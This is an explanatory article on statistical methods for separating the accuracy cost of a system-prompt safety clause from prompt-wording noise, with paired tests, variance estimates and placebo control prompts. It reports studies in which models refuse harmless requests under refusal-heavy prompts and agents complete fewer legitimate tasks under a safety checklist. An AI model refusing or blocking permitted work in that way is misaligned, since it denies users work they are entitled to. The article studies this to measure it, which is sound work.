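# Separating the cost of a safety instruction from prompt-wording noise in language models

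## What a safety clause's cost is, and why wording can hide it

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. The company behind a chatbot usually gives the model a system prompt. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) describe this as a block of ordinary-language instructions, placed ahead of the user's input, that sets the model's persona, safety limits, output format or field of expertise. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude apps, which run to many paragraphs and cover topics ranging from product facts to the use of bullet points.

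A safety clause is a sentence or short passage in a prompt that tells the model to refuse, check, warn about or avoid something for safety reasons. Some clauses are general. One of the 20 short prompts that Usama and Chang tested reads, in full, "Always prioritize user safety. If unsure, err on the side of caution." Others name a subject, like this one from Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026): "Claude does not provide synthesis, production, or distribution guidance for illegal substances." Others set out a procedure. A clause in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) covers parents who ask about the dose of an over-the-counter medicine. The model should ask for the child's age and weight if the parent has given neither, and should never give a number from memory.

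People use benchmarks to measure how such a clause affects a model's usefulness. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. HumanEval, for instance, has 164 programming problems. Each answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the average score is the accuracy. For agents, which are models that carry out multi-step jobs with software tools, the equivalent measure is the completion rate, the share of jobs finished properly.

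The clause cost is the model's accuracy (or completion rate) on harmless tasks without the clause minus its accuracy with the clause, in percentage points. A positive cost means the model does worse with the clause. The measure excludes harmful requests, such as one for a bomb recipe, because the clause is meant to make the model refuse them.

### How a clause can lower a score

There are three main routes:

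- The model refuses a harmless task, often one that looks like a harmful one.
- The model attempts the task but reasons about it differently, and goes wrong.
- The model finds the right answer but breaks the expected format, for example by adding a warning where the marking program looks for a single letter.

The most direct evidence comes from refusals. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of system prompt. They separately measured how well each model told unsafe requests from safe ones and how ready it was to refuse, since a refusal rate combines the two. The prompts mostly changed the models' readiness to refuse. All 13 models were readier to refuse under prompts that stressed refusal than under prompts that stressed answering, while their ability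 to tell safe and unsafe requests apart changed less and in no consistent direction.

A discriminability score of 2.4 is typical of the study's averages. For a model with that score, the study's formulas imply that moving from the average "answer" setting to the average "refuse" setting would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to about 82%, and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to about 7%. The safe requests came from XSTest, a benchmark of questions that sound dangerous but are not, so a set of algebra problems should provoke far fewer refusals. The three proprietary models were also tested on only 28 to 30 requests each.

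The best evidence for the other two routes comes from instructions unrelated to safety. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) took problems that a model had already solved and added requirements drawn from its correct answer, such as a length, a keyword or a method. Each model had already met these requirements, yet all 21 models now failed some of the problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, keeping 91.4% of its successes on average. Qi and colleagues read 50 failures by hand and found that most were either faulty reasoning or correct solutions that missed an output requirement, such as a unit. Extra instructions can clearly cause failures, but whether safety clauses do is a separate question.

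### One insertion, several changes

When a developer adds a safety clause and the score drops, the clause's meaning may be only part of the cause. The addition also makes the prompt longer, moves later text further down, and changes the surface form, for example by adding a line break, a capitalized NEVER, or a sixth bullet. Changing only a prompt's wording or layout can move accuracy by several points, so a raw before-and-after difference combines the effect of the new meaning with the effects of these other changes.

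Qi and colleagues ran a check that shows how much of a score drop can come from something other than the added requirements, although they drew a milder conclusion from it. They paraphrased the mathematics problems to match the length of the versions with requirements, without adding any requirement. Qwen2.5-7B then solved 92.7% of the problems it had solved before, against 86.5% with the requirements. The paraphrase alone lowered the score by 7.3 points, more than half of the 13.5-point drop with requirements, though they call this loss negligible. Across the six models in this check, the drop from the paraphrase alone was between about a fifth and about 70% as large as the drop with requirements. This is partly because the test contains only problems that the model got right once, so any disturbance can only lower the score. Estimating the effect of the requirements alone therefore requires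 a baseline for comparison.

Position also mattered. When Qi and colleagues moved the same requirements from after the problem to before it, Qwen2.5-7B lost another 6.0 points and OpenReasoning-Nemotron-14B gained 3.5.

Something similar happens with agents. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *DEPUTYBENCH*, built simulated office tasks, such as approving a payment, in two versions: one where the requester has permission and one where the agent ought to hold back. Three models carried out 174 runs of the legitimate versions under each of several prompts. A generic checklist of things to verify, effectively a safety clause, lowered completion by 5.2 points. Neutral administrative records, with no safety content, raised it by 5.2. These figures can't simply be subtracted, because Zhao and Lin matched the neutral text to a different condition, not the checklist, and its gain shrank to 3.5 points against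 a baseline with twice as many runs. Still, the checklist result alone doesn't show that text with no safety content can raise completion by as much as the checklist lowered it.

Many published comparisons simply test a prompt with and without the safety text. In *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of whether agents take forbidden actions through their tools, the safety condition adds three sentences to the prompt and the neutral condition adds nothing. This suits the study's purpose, which was to see whether the forbidden actions persist after an explicit warning, but it would be a poor way to measure how much the warning hurts performance. In *PsychoSafe*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) compare a one-sentence prompt ("You are a helpful assistant") with a long one containing a complete scheme for supportive refusals, including helplines and worked examples, and report that performance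 on ordinary tasks held up. That result applies to the long prompt as a whole, so the refusal instructions could still have caused a small loss that a gain from something else in the prompt offset.

Two additions of the same length can affect a model differently. Usama and Chang tested persona prompts ("You are a grumpy old man who hates technology") and safety prompts, which were about 14 and 15 tokens long (a token is a word or piece of a word). On average, the persona prompts noticeably changed the internal activity of about half of a model's layers, while the safety prompts did so in only 7%. This is weak evidence that a one-line safety clause will reduce accuracy only slightly, because they measured average internal change over 100 general queries, not accuracy. A clause that spoils three answers in a hundred might barely affect that average.

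### An invented example: 81 against 84

In a made-up example with ordinary numbers, an assistant's system prompt has ten clauses, three of them about safety. The developer suspects that one of the safety clauses hurts performance, so she runs the same 100 harmless benchmark questions with the full prompt and with that clause removed. The assistant gets 81 right with the clause and 84 without it, so the clause's measured cost is 3 points.

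| | Right without the clause | Wrong without the clause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right with the clause** | 76 | 5 | 81 |
| **Wrong with the clause** | 8 | 11 | 19 |
| **Total** | 84 | 16 | 100 |

How seriously she should take the 3 points depends on how much a score varies with the choice of questions. A score on 100 questions is an estimate of the assistant's true accuracy, meaning its accuracy on all questions of that kind, and another 100 questions would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error is the typical size of the difference between the estimate and the true accuracy. For an accuracy *p* measured on *N* questions, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), which is 3.9 percentage points for a score of 81 out of 100. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, in this case from 73 to 89. The 95% means that if many people repeated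 the study with new questions and each calculated an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of this uncertainty. Question noise comes from which questions happened to be drawn, and run noise comes from the model answering the same question differently on different runs. Repeating the run reduces only the run noise. In Wang's example, two models score 50 and 52 on the same 100 true-or-false questions. Even if each model always answered each question the same way, the 2-point lead would mean little, because the number of questions that happen to suit a model varies by about 5 from one set of 100 to the next.

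The developer does have the advantage of having tested both prompts on the same questions. If two students score 60% and 50% on different exams, the gap may exist because one exam was easier, but that can't be the reason if they took the same exam. A paired comparison uses this advantage by analyzing the difference between the two prompts' results on each question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which adapts standard experimental statistics to language models, recommends reporting these paired differences with their standard errors.

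Pairing scores and averaging over repeated runs can make much smaller differences detectable. Wang gives the example of two models that each solve about half of the HumanEval problems. If their scores are treated as unrelated, they must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing lowers that threshold to about 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

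In the invented example, pairing sets aside 87 questions, the 76 that both prompts got right and the 11 that both got wrong. The comparison depends on the other 13, a disagreement rate of 13%. The prompt without the clause got 8 of these right, and the prompt with it got the other 5. With 13 tosses of a fair coin, a split at least that uneven happens more than half the time.

### Two questions that need different evidence

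The developer might want to know either of two things, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

She might want to know whether one exact prompt scores worse than another, which can be called the exact-prompt question. It concerns two fixed texts, so she can answer it with more data of the same kind, from more benchmark questions or more runs, and a paired analysis.

Or she might want to know whether the content of the clause lowers accuracy however someone words it. More benchmark questions are of limited help here. With 100,000 of them she could measure the difference between her two texts to a fraction of a point, but she would still have tested only one wording of the clause, in one position, against no clause. To answer her question, she has to write the clause in several ways and compare it with other text of similar length that has no safety content. Gupta and Tanwisuth did part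 of this by writing three versions of each of their prompts. Zhao and Lin used a single rewrite in each category of a separate wording test, and they warn that this cannot establish robustness to wording in general.

The two answers can differ, and the right response depends on whether they do. If the exact prompt loses 3 points but four other phrasings of the same rule lose nothing, the developer should rephrase the clause and keep the rule. If every phrasing loses 3 points, she has a real trade-off between accuracy and whatever the clause protects. The exact-prompt answer is enough for a text that will ship and stay unchanged, but few do, and a result for one wording may not hold after the next edit. According to Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts*, the company revises these prompts periodically, and some models have had several dated versions.

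### What a wrong answer costs

A developer who wrongly believes that a safety clause reduces task completion may delete a useful clause, and she won't see the damage on her benchmark because it contains only harmless tasks. A team that looked only at completion might well cut the checklist in Zhao and Lin's study. The 95% interval for its effect on completion ran from -10.9 to +0.6 points, so the data are compatible with a serious loss and with none. On tasks where the agent should have held back, the same checklist raised safety by 6.3 points, with an interval from 2.9 to 10.3. Prompt optimizers, programs that edit a prompt and keep the edits that score well, can also delete such a clause without anyone considering its purpose.

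If testing misses a clause's cost, a bad clause can stay in the prompt. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to the prompt of its programming tool Claude Code that limited the length of the model's messages. This was not a safety clause, but the same thing would happen with one. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had found no regressions. The company investigated further only after users complained of worse results. It removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, using a broader set of evaluations, and one of these showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic gave no margin of error for that figure. It removed the instruction four days after shipping it.

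## Measuring how far scores move when only the wording changes

To judge a gap like the one between 81 and 84, the developer needs to know how much her benchmark score moves when she rewords the prompt without changing its meaning. The standard deviation of that movement is τ. She can measure τ on the prompt without the safety clause, so that the clause doesn't affect the result.

### Estimating τ

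1. Write about ten versions of the prompt that ask for the same thing. Change the wording, sentence order and layout in ways that a colleague editing the prompt might.
2. Have someone else check that the versions mean the same, and fix the list before scoring anything.
3. Run every version on the same questions, with the same model settings and marking rule.
4. Record which questions each version got right, as well as the totals.

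The choice of versions determines what τ measures. Ten versions that differ only in punctuation will usually give a smaller τ than ten complete rewrites. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, warn that harsher changes would automatically raise their sensitivity measure. For the equivalence check, the developer could use the method of Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They showed each pair of versions to three people, who rated how closely the two matched in the task they called for (the average was 76 out of 100). They also confirmed that the versions shared few words, since near-copies would make a prompt look more stable than it is.

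The standard deviation of the ten scores reflects both τ and sampling error. Ten versions with the same true accuracy would still get different scores on 100 questions, since each would happen to get a few questions right that others missed.

The size of this error depends on the disagreement rate between versions, *q*. Each question adds +1, −1 or 0 to the difference between the two versions' totals, and it adds something other than 0 on a share *q* of the questions. With *N* questions, the sampling variance of the difference in accuracy is therefore about *q*/*N*. The variance of a set of scores equals half the average squared difference between pairs, so sampling error adds about *q̄*/(2*N*) to it, where *q̄* is the average disagreement rate over all pairs. If *S*² is the observed variance of the scores, then

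τ² ≈ *S*² − *q̄*/(2*N*).

With one run per version, *q̄* also counts disagreements that come from run noise, so the subtraction removes that as well.

Suppose the developer's ten versions score 80, 81, 82, 83, 84, 84, 85, 86, 87 and 88 on her 100 questions, and two versions disagree on 10 questions on average. The scores have a standard deviation of 2.6 points and a variance of 6.7 squared points. The correction is 0.10/200, or 5.0 squared points. Subtracting it leaves 1.7 squared points, so τ is about 1.3 points. Three quarters of the variance came from having only 100 questions. With 1,000 questions, the correction would be 0.5 squared points.

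Subtracting *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*, the squared standard error of a single score, would be a mistake because she tested every version on the same questions, and that formula suits versions tested on different ones. It gives 13.4 squared points here, twice the variance she observed. If the correct formula gives a negative number, the test was too small to measure τ, and she shouldn't conclude that wording has no effect.

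The number of versions also limits how precisely the standard deviation can be estimated. If true accuracies follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate with ten versions, and from about 0.8 to 1.5 times with twenty. The subtraction adds further uncertainty that these intervals don't include.

Sampling error can easily determine which prompt looks best. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 prompts for each of two benchmarks and tested them on three small open models, using five random subsets of the questions. When Mistral 7B answered subsets of 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, a different prompt scored highest on each of the five subsets.

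The best prompt often changed from one subset to another even when the overall ranking was stable. For the model Phi-3 on 200 school mathematics problems, the rank correlation between subsets averaged 0.91 (1 means an identical order), yet two subsets agreed on the best prompt only 20% of the time. The 20 prompts differed in their advice on reasoning and output format as well as in wording, so pure rewordings would probably have closer scores and be even harder to rank.

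### Converting a published spread into a standard deviation

Many studies report only the spread, which is the gap between the best and worst versions' scores. The spread tends to grow with the number of versions, because a larger sample is more likely to include extreme scores. For normally distributed scores, the average spread is about 2.3 standard deviations with five versions, 3.1 with ten, 3.7 with twenty and 5.0 with a hundred. The developer's ten scores have a spread of 8 points. Dividing 8 by 3.1 gives a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, the same as she calculated directly.

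That figure still includes sampling error. Ten versions with identical true accuracy that disagreed on 10% of questions would have an average spread of nearly 7 points on a set of 100 questions. The conversion also fails if one version breaks completely, for instance because the model answers in a format the marking program can't read. One such failure determines the whole spread, so a list of all the scores is much more useful.

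### Formatting effects from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1

The best-known early evidence comes from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They wrote a grammar that generates equivalent formats by changing the separators, spacing, capitalization and numbering, for example "Passage:" or "PASSAGE -", while keeping the words of the instruction the same. They tested these formats on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks using FormatSpread, a program that searches for the best and worst formats without scoring every one in full.

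With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points across the models and settings tested, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.4. The largest gap was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. Larger models, more worked examples in the prompt and training to follow instructions did not remove the effect.

For GPT-3.5, the median spread across 320 formats was 6.4 points and the largest was 56. The average spread of 320 normal draws is nearly 6 standard deviations, so the median suggests a standard deviation of only about 1.1 points. Dividing by 3.1 instead would roughly double that estimate. The 1.1 figure is itself rough because FormatSpread scored many formats on only part of the data.

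Sclar and colleagues also found that a statistically significant result can reverse when the format changes. When they compared LLaMA-2-13B with LLaMA-2-70B, a model that led by at least 2 points in one format had a 14% chance of trailing by at least 2 points in another. In 76% of these reversals, both results were significant on 1,000 questions. Each test correctly identified the better model for its exact prompt format but could not show which model was better across formats.

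According to the review in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks in 2024 and found that paraphrasing the instructions changed which models ranked highest.

Stronger models moved much less. Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, compared ways of making models less sensitive to format. They tested two frontier models of the time, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, on ten tasks. The standard deviation of scores across formats averaged 1.0 points for GPT-4.1 and 1.5 for DeepSeek V3, against 5.2 for Llama 3.1 8B and 5.8 for Qwen 2.5 7B. On some tasks, however, both frontier models still had spreads of 8 to 10 points.

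The spreads averaged 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, close to three times the standard deviations, as the conversion for ten versions predicts. The standard deviations come from raw scores, so τ should be somewhat smaller. Majority voting over several formats cut the figure to 0.5 for GPT-4.1 and 0.9 for DeepSeek V3. Voting makes the system more stable, but it wouldn't measure how the developer's single prompt behaves.

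Format changes leave the wording of instructions intact, but someone editing a system prompt usually rewrites them. *KairosAgent* (2026), a study of a forecasting agent, reworded the part of the system prompt that governs when the agent should use its tools. Accuracy changed by +0.17, −1.95 and +1.71 points in three subject areas. If each change is the difference between two random wordings, the standard deviation across wordings would be about 1.1 points, including sampling error. This estimate rests on only three differences, but the test is close to what a developer would do.

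### Adding text that doesn't change the task

Romanou and colleagues built Brittlebench, the broadest of these tests, by altering the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks in 15 ways that should leave the correct answer unchanged. A judge model checked 2,400 examples of the riskiest alterations and rated 99.8% as keeping the information needed to answer.

The tests covered six open models and two commercial ones: Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5 with its internal reasoning set to the minimum. Neither commercial model is its company's latest. The table gives the change in accuracy from the original version, averaged over the six benchmarks. The original scores were 78.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 74.0% for GPT-5.

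| Change to the question | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Word level** | | |
| Typos | −4.3 | −9.3 |
| Common short words deleted | −4.6 | −8.3 |
| Runs of extra spaces | −6.5 | −4.5 |
| Spaces around punctuation | −0.2 | −3.7 |
| Words merged | −1.9 | −3.8 |
| Words split | −1.9 | −3.6 |
| **Padding at both ends** | | |
| Quotation marks | −1.9 | −0.8 |
| Spaces | +1.5 | +0.8 |
| Blank lines | +1.0 | −0.1 |
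| **Prompt augmentation** | | |
| Persona | −1.0 | −4.0 |
| Emotional phrase | −0.6 | −4.1 |
| Explanatory paraphrase | −1.6 | −4.8 |
| **Paraphrase** | | |
| Different words | −0.1 | −4.8 |
| Different sentence structure | −0.4 | −5.7 |
| Free rewriting | +0.1 | −4.6 |

The summary figures in Brittlebench are higher than the typical change because they use the worst result in each group. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's figure for word-level changes is the 6.5 points it lost to extra spaces. The worst of six results will also tend to look worse than the worst of three, even if the groups are equally harmful.

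The prompt augmentation rows most closely resemble adding a safety clause, because they add text without changing the task. The three additions lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 0.6 to 1.6 points. If a real safety clause lowered its score by 1 point, that drop would be no bigger than the one from adding a persona.

GPT-5 lost at least 4 points with each addition, but paraphrasing the question without adding anything lowered its score just as much. A before-and-after test would show a 4.0-point drop from adding a persona, yet the version with the persona scored 1.0 point higher than the average of the three paraphrases. The original wording happened to score well, so a comparison with it alone wrongly attributes the loss of that advantage to the added text. The developer can avoid this error by comparing versions with the safety clause to several versions without it.

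The drop in score also varied a lot between benchmarks. When Romanou and colleagues repeatedly resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% interval for the drop from the worst augmentation was 0.3 to 4.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.6 to 11.6 points for GPT-5. An average over six benchmarks is therefore a poor predictor of how one addition will change the score on another benchmark.

Among the open models, even the direction of the effect changed. Llama 3.1 70B lost 5.3 points with a persona and gained 2.1 with an explanatory paraphrase. When the prompt also contained a few worked examples, it lost 14.7 points with the persona and 4.1 with the paraphrase. With a persona, Qwen3 32B lost 0.4 points without worked examples and gained 2.5 with them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, augmentation raised the score of Llama 3.3 70B by 11.8 points and lowered that of Qwen3 32B by 11.3.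 The score loss measured for a clause in one setup may therefore not hold in another, even for the same model.

The order of answer options affects some models far more than others. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) includes a survey question about how closely people follow politics. Reversing the options changed the share of answers in the first category by 10.6 points for a Mistral model, but by half a point or less for models from OpenAI and Qwen. These figures measure changes in opinion, not accuracy, so they don't give a value of τ, but they suggest keeping the option order fixed across all prompt versions.

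### Changed answers and changed averages

Romanou and colleagues also split the variance in each model's results into two parts. One part comes from some questions being consistently harder than others, and the other comes from the model answering one version of a question correctly and another version incorrectly. The second part made up about half of the total variance for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

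The prompt part counts every answer that a rewording changes, while τ depends only on the average, so the prompt part is not an estimate of wording noise. If a rewording turns ten wrong answers into right ones and ten right answers into wrong ones, the prompt part counts all twenty changes even though the accuracy stays the same.

The prompt part is half the average disagreement rate. If a share *a* of the versions get a question right, the variance for that question is *a*(1 − *a*), and two randomly chosen versions disagree on it with probability 2*a*(1 − *a*). At Claude Opus 4.5's level of accuracy, a prompt share of one quarter means that two versions disagree on roughly 8 or 9 questions in 100. The average disagreement rate is the *q̄* in the correction for sampling error. It helps the developer plan how many questions she needs, but it doesn't give her a value for τ.

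Even as a measure of changed answers, the prompt share is an upper bound. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, so their figure includes any answers that would have changed if the same prompt had been run again. It also includes answers changed by typos and missing words, which careful edits to a system prompt wouldn't introduce.

### Real errors or marking errors?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and scored the answers in two ways. The conventional method for multiple-choice questions takes the option to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer. In the alternative, the model writes a reply, and a second model, the judge, decides whether it matches the correct answer.

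The marking method made a very large difference in some cases. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation between templates for Gemma-2 9B was 28 points with the conventional method and 0.5 with a judge. Using a judge also raised the average rank correlation between templates for the four open models from 0.30 to 0.92. Most of the apparent instability in the models' ability came from the conventional method failing on certain templates.

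This result depends on marking that accepts a correct answer in any form, which doesn't require a judge model. For the MATH benchmark, Hua and colleagues used a program that recognizes equivalent mathematical expressions, and its scores were about as stable as the judge's.

Human markers then checked answers to 50 questions per benchmark, and their verdicts closely matched the judge's. All 12 templates gave the same result for 73% of the questions, which Hua and colleagues take as evidence of stability. The other 27% changed between right and wrong at least once, as did 48% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Even with accurate marking, many answers change, but most of the changes cancel out in the average.

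Brittlebench is open to the same objection, because its marking program accepts an answer only inside a particular tag. Some of the drops in its scores may be formatting failures, but typos and stray spaces probably cause some real mistakes too. In a separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5, Romanou and colleagues left out every question where they couldn't extract an answer, and three word-level changes still lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2%. When the model reasoned step by step first, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.6%.

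The two studies' results for clean rewordings are closer than their titles suggest. Claude Opus 4.5 lost at most 0.4 points to any paraphrase, even under strict marking. GPT-5 is the exception, with a loss of about 5 points. Its answers would have to be marked again with a more lenient method to find out how much of that loss comes from the rewording rather than the strict marking.

Judge models also work from prompts, so wording can affect their scores too. Subasic and colleagues tested five judge models across 12 datasets, giving each judge five wordings of the same marking instructions. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.89 across five runs of identical instructions, but only 0.24 across rewordings.

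Much of that instability came from judging matters of taste, such as whether a reply in a conversation is interesting. When judges marked correctness against a reference answer, which is closer to what Hua and colleagues did, kappa averaged 0.47, and one judge reached 0.85. Even then, on the reading comprehension benchmark SQuAD v2, the ranking of four models changed in 43% of the comparisons between judge prompts, although the answers being judged were the same.

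That is a reason to trust any one judge prompt less, but Hua and colleagues' main result still holds because they checked their judge against people. They also repeated the ARC-Challenge test with a different judge. Six of the seven standard deviations barely changed, but Gemini 2.0 Flash's was 2.0 points when it judged its own answers and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them. A carelessly chosen judge can therefore add variation that looks like wording noise but doesn't come from the tested model.

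To measure the effect of a safety clause, the developer should fix one marking method in advance and check by hand a sample of its verdicts on answers produced with and without the clause. Marking the same answers both strictly and leniently would show whether the clause has only broken the answer format. If the score falls only under strict marking, the model still answers correctly as often as before, but the format errors matter if her product relies on software to read the answers.

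### What τ implies for a 3-point gap

The studies give a rough idea of τ for different models. The figures below are standard deviations between versions, in percentage points, uncorrected for sampling error.

| Models and tasks | What changed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, ten tasks (Seleznyov and colleagues) | Format | 5.2 and 5.8 |
| GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, ten tasks (Seleznyov and colleagues) | Format | 1.0 and 1.5 |
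| Seven models, ARC-Challenge, GPT-4o-mini as judge (Hua and colleagues) | Template | 0.4 to 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, average of six benchmarks (Romanou and colleagues) | Original and three paraphrases | 0.2 |
| GPT-5, average of six benchmarks (Romanou and colleagues) | Original and three paraphrases | 2.6 |

The Brittlebench figures, calculated here from the published accuracies, may understate τ for a single benchmark, because gains and losses on different benchmarks partly cancel out. For a capable model and sensible marking, a reasonable first guess is 0.5 to 1.5 points, though this can be too low, as it is for GPT-5.

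The difference between two single wordings has a standard deviation of √2 × τ, since both of them vary. If τ is 1 point, wording alone would produce a gap of 3 points or more about 3% of the time. If τ is 2 points, it would do so about 29% of the time. These percentages are for an unlimited number of questions. With a finite number, sampling error adds to the variation. If a study uses only one wording on each side, √2 × τ also limits how small an effect it can detect, however many questions it uses.

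### Why equivalent wordings give different results

Researchers partly understand why rewording a prompt changes scores. A model converts text into tokens and then into long lists of numbers, its internal representation, and two sentences that mean the same thing to a person can differ at both stages. Sclar and colleagues found that tasks where different formats produced more clearly separate internal representations also tended to have larger spreads in accuracy.

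*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) measures how far seven kinds of prompt change shift this representation in 11 models. In the Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families, smaller models were more sensitive to changes in the second half of a prompt and larger ones to changes in the first half. Because system prompts come first, edits to them may still affect larger models, though both families are well behind current models.

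Sometimes the output shows why a score fell. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, word-level changes cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. Romanou and colleagues found that models copied the damaged words into their code, so a program with sound logic failed to run because a variable name had a space in the middle.

In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues analyzed 132,000 prompt variants and found that higher average performance went with lower variance. They credit specialist vocabulary and explicit instructions about what to do. Part of the pattern may arise because scores close to 100% have little room to move.

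These results don't let anyone predict which of two equivalent wordings will score higher. Subasic and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.11) between how similar their judge prompts were in meaning and how well the resulting verdicts agreed. Sclar and colleagues found that how well a format works on one model is only weakly related to how well it works on another. A developer who switches to a new model therefore has to measure τ again.

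## Choosing control prompts that isolate the clause

τ measures how far the developer's score moves when she rewords a prompt. With τ alone, she can't tell whether a 3-point drop comes from a clause's safety content or from having one more bullet in the prompt. To separate the two, she needs control prompts that each differ from the prompt with the clause in one known way. Experimenters call each version in such a comparison an arm.

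### A matched set for one clause

Suppose the clause she suspects is the fourth of the ten bullets in her system prompt. The table shows one set of arms for testing it. Each text goes in the fourth bullet unless the table gives another position, and the rest of the prompt stays the same. Every inserted sentence has 19 words.

| Arm | Text |
|---|---|
| Safety clause | Before answering, check whether the request could lead to physical harm, and decline any part of it that could. |
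| Paraphrase 1 | Check each request for possible physical harm before you reply, and turn down any part that might cause it. |
| Paraphrase 2 | If any part of a request could get someone physically hurt, decline that part; check for this before answering. |
| Placebo 1 | Before answering, note whether the request arrived on a weekday, and treat requests from every day the same way. |
| Placebo 2 | Before answering, note that the support team's office is on the top floor, and that visitors take the elevator. |
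| Placebo 3 | The assistant is available on weekdays and on weekends, and the same version serves all users in every region. |
| No clause | (bullet deleted, leaving nine) |
| Null edit | (bullet deleted, and "only when the user asks" changed to "only if the user asks" in another bullet) |
| Moved clause | The safety clause, as the last bullet |
| Moved placebo | Placebo 1, as the last bullet |

Comparing the safety clause with no clause gives the clause cost but doesn't show its cause.

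A placebo clause is added text with no safety content that matches the safety clause in length, position and format. It lets her split the cost in two:

clause cost = (no clause − placebo) + (placebo − safety clause).

The first bracket is the effect of adding a sentence of that length and form, and the second is the effect of the safety content. If her three placebos averaged 82, compared with 84 without the clause and 81 with it, the extra sentence would account for 2 of the 3 points lost and the safety content for 1. Deleting the clause would still recover all 3 points, but deleting another bullet of that length might recover 2 and keep the safety rule.

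A good placebo is unlikely to affect the score. "Think carefully" might raise it, and "Keep answers brief" might lower it. The experimenter can't be sure that any one sentence has no effect, so she needs several. Differences between them can also help explain a drop in the score. Placebo 1 asks for a pointless check, while placebo 3 only states a fact. If placebo 1 lowers the score as much as the safety clause does and placebo 3 doesn't lower it, the drop probably comes from giving the model something extra to check, whatever the subject.

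The paraphrases show whether the drop in performance comes from the rule or from one wording of it. *Skill Use or Skill Theater?* (2026) illustrates the pattern to expect when content matters. The researchers gave models written procedures for logic and mathematics problems. Paraphrasing or renaming a procedure preserved most of its effect on accuracy, while putting different content under the old name removed the largest gains.

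A placebo prompt can also produce nearly all of an apparent effect. İşcan (2026), in *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?*, tested a long system prompt that told a very small programming model to try to prove its own solutions wrong, as the philosopher Karl Popper recommended for scientific theories. With eight attempts at each of 164 problems, the model solved 34.8% without the prompt and 56.7% with it. A placebo of the same length, containing ordinary programming advice, reached 54.3%. The Popperian prompt's 22-point gain was only 2.4 points larger than the placebo's, a difference that could easily be chance. The placebo wasn't inert, since good advice can help, but the comparison still weakens the claim that the Popperian content caused the gain.

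İşcan's *Form, Not Content?* (2026) sets out two gates for claims of this kind. A prompt has to beat no intervention, and then beat its placebo. The developer shouldn't apply the first gate when testing whether a safety clause lowers her score. If the extra text raises the score by 3 points and the safety content lowers it by 3, the prompts with and without the clause will score the same, and only the comparison with the placebo will show the drop.

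### What irrelevant text and added length do

Placebo prompts are worth running only if neutral text can change a score, and for additions as short as a clause, the effect on accuracy is often small. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) padded each item in a batch with sentences such as "The sky is blue", which raised the average item length from 136 tokens to 326. Success rates stayed broadly similar. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, compared a misleading paragraph with a neutral one of the same length. Accuracy stayed close to 100% with the neutral paragraph and fell much further with the misleading one.

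Much longer additions can hurt performance, though researchers disagree about why. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that the performance of two models fell by at least 7.9% even when 30,000 filler tokens were hidden from them, so that the filler only increased the distance between the evidence and the question. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, objects that hiding text leaves a gap unlike anything in the models' training data. When Qwen2.5-1.5B had to find a code in a text of 32,000 tokens, hiding the filler lowered its score by 46 points, but leaving the same filler visible did not lower it at all. A 19-word clause is about a thousand times shorter than the filler in either study.

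The kind of filler mattered far more in Liu's tests. Accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when the filler was statements in the same form as the evidence, some of which gave a rival code for the same item. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the same model scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with the same amount of blank space. These are small models, but the results suggest writing placebos as ordinary sentences and leaving out anything that resembles the benchmark's facts.

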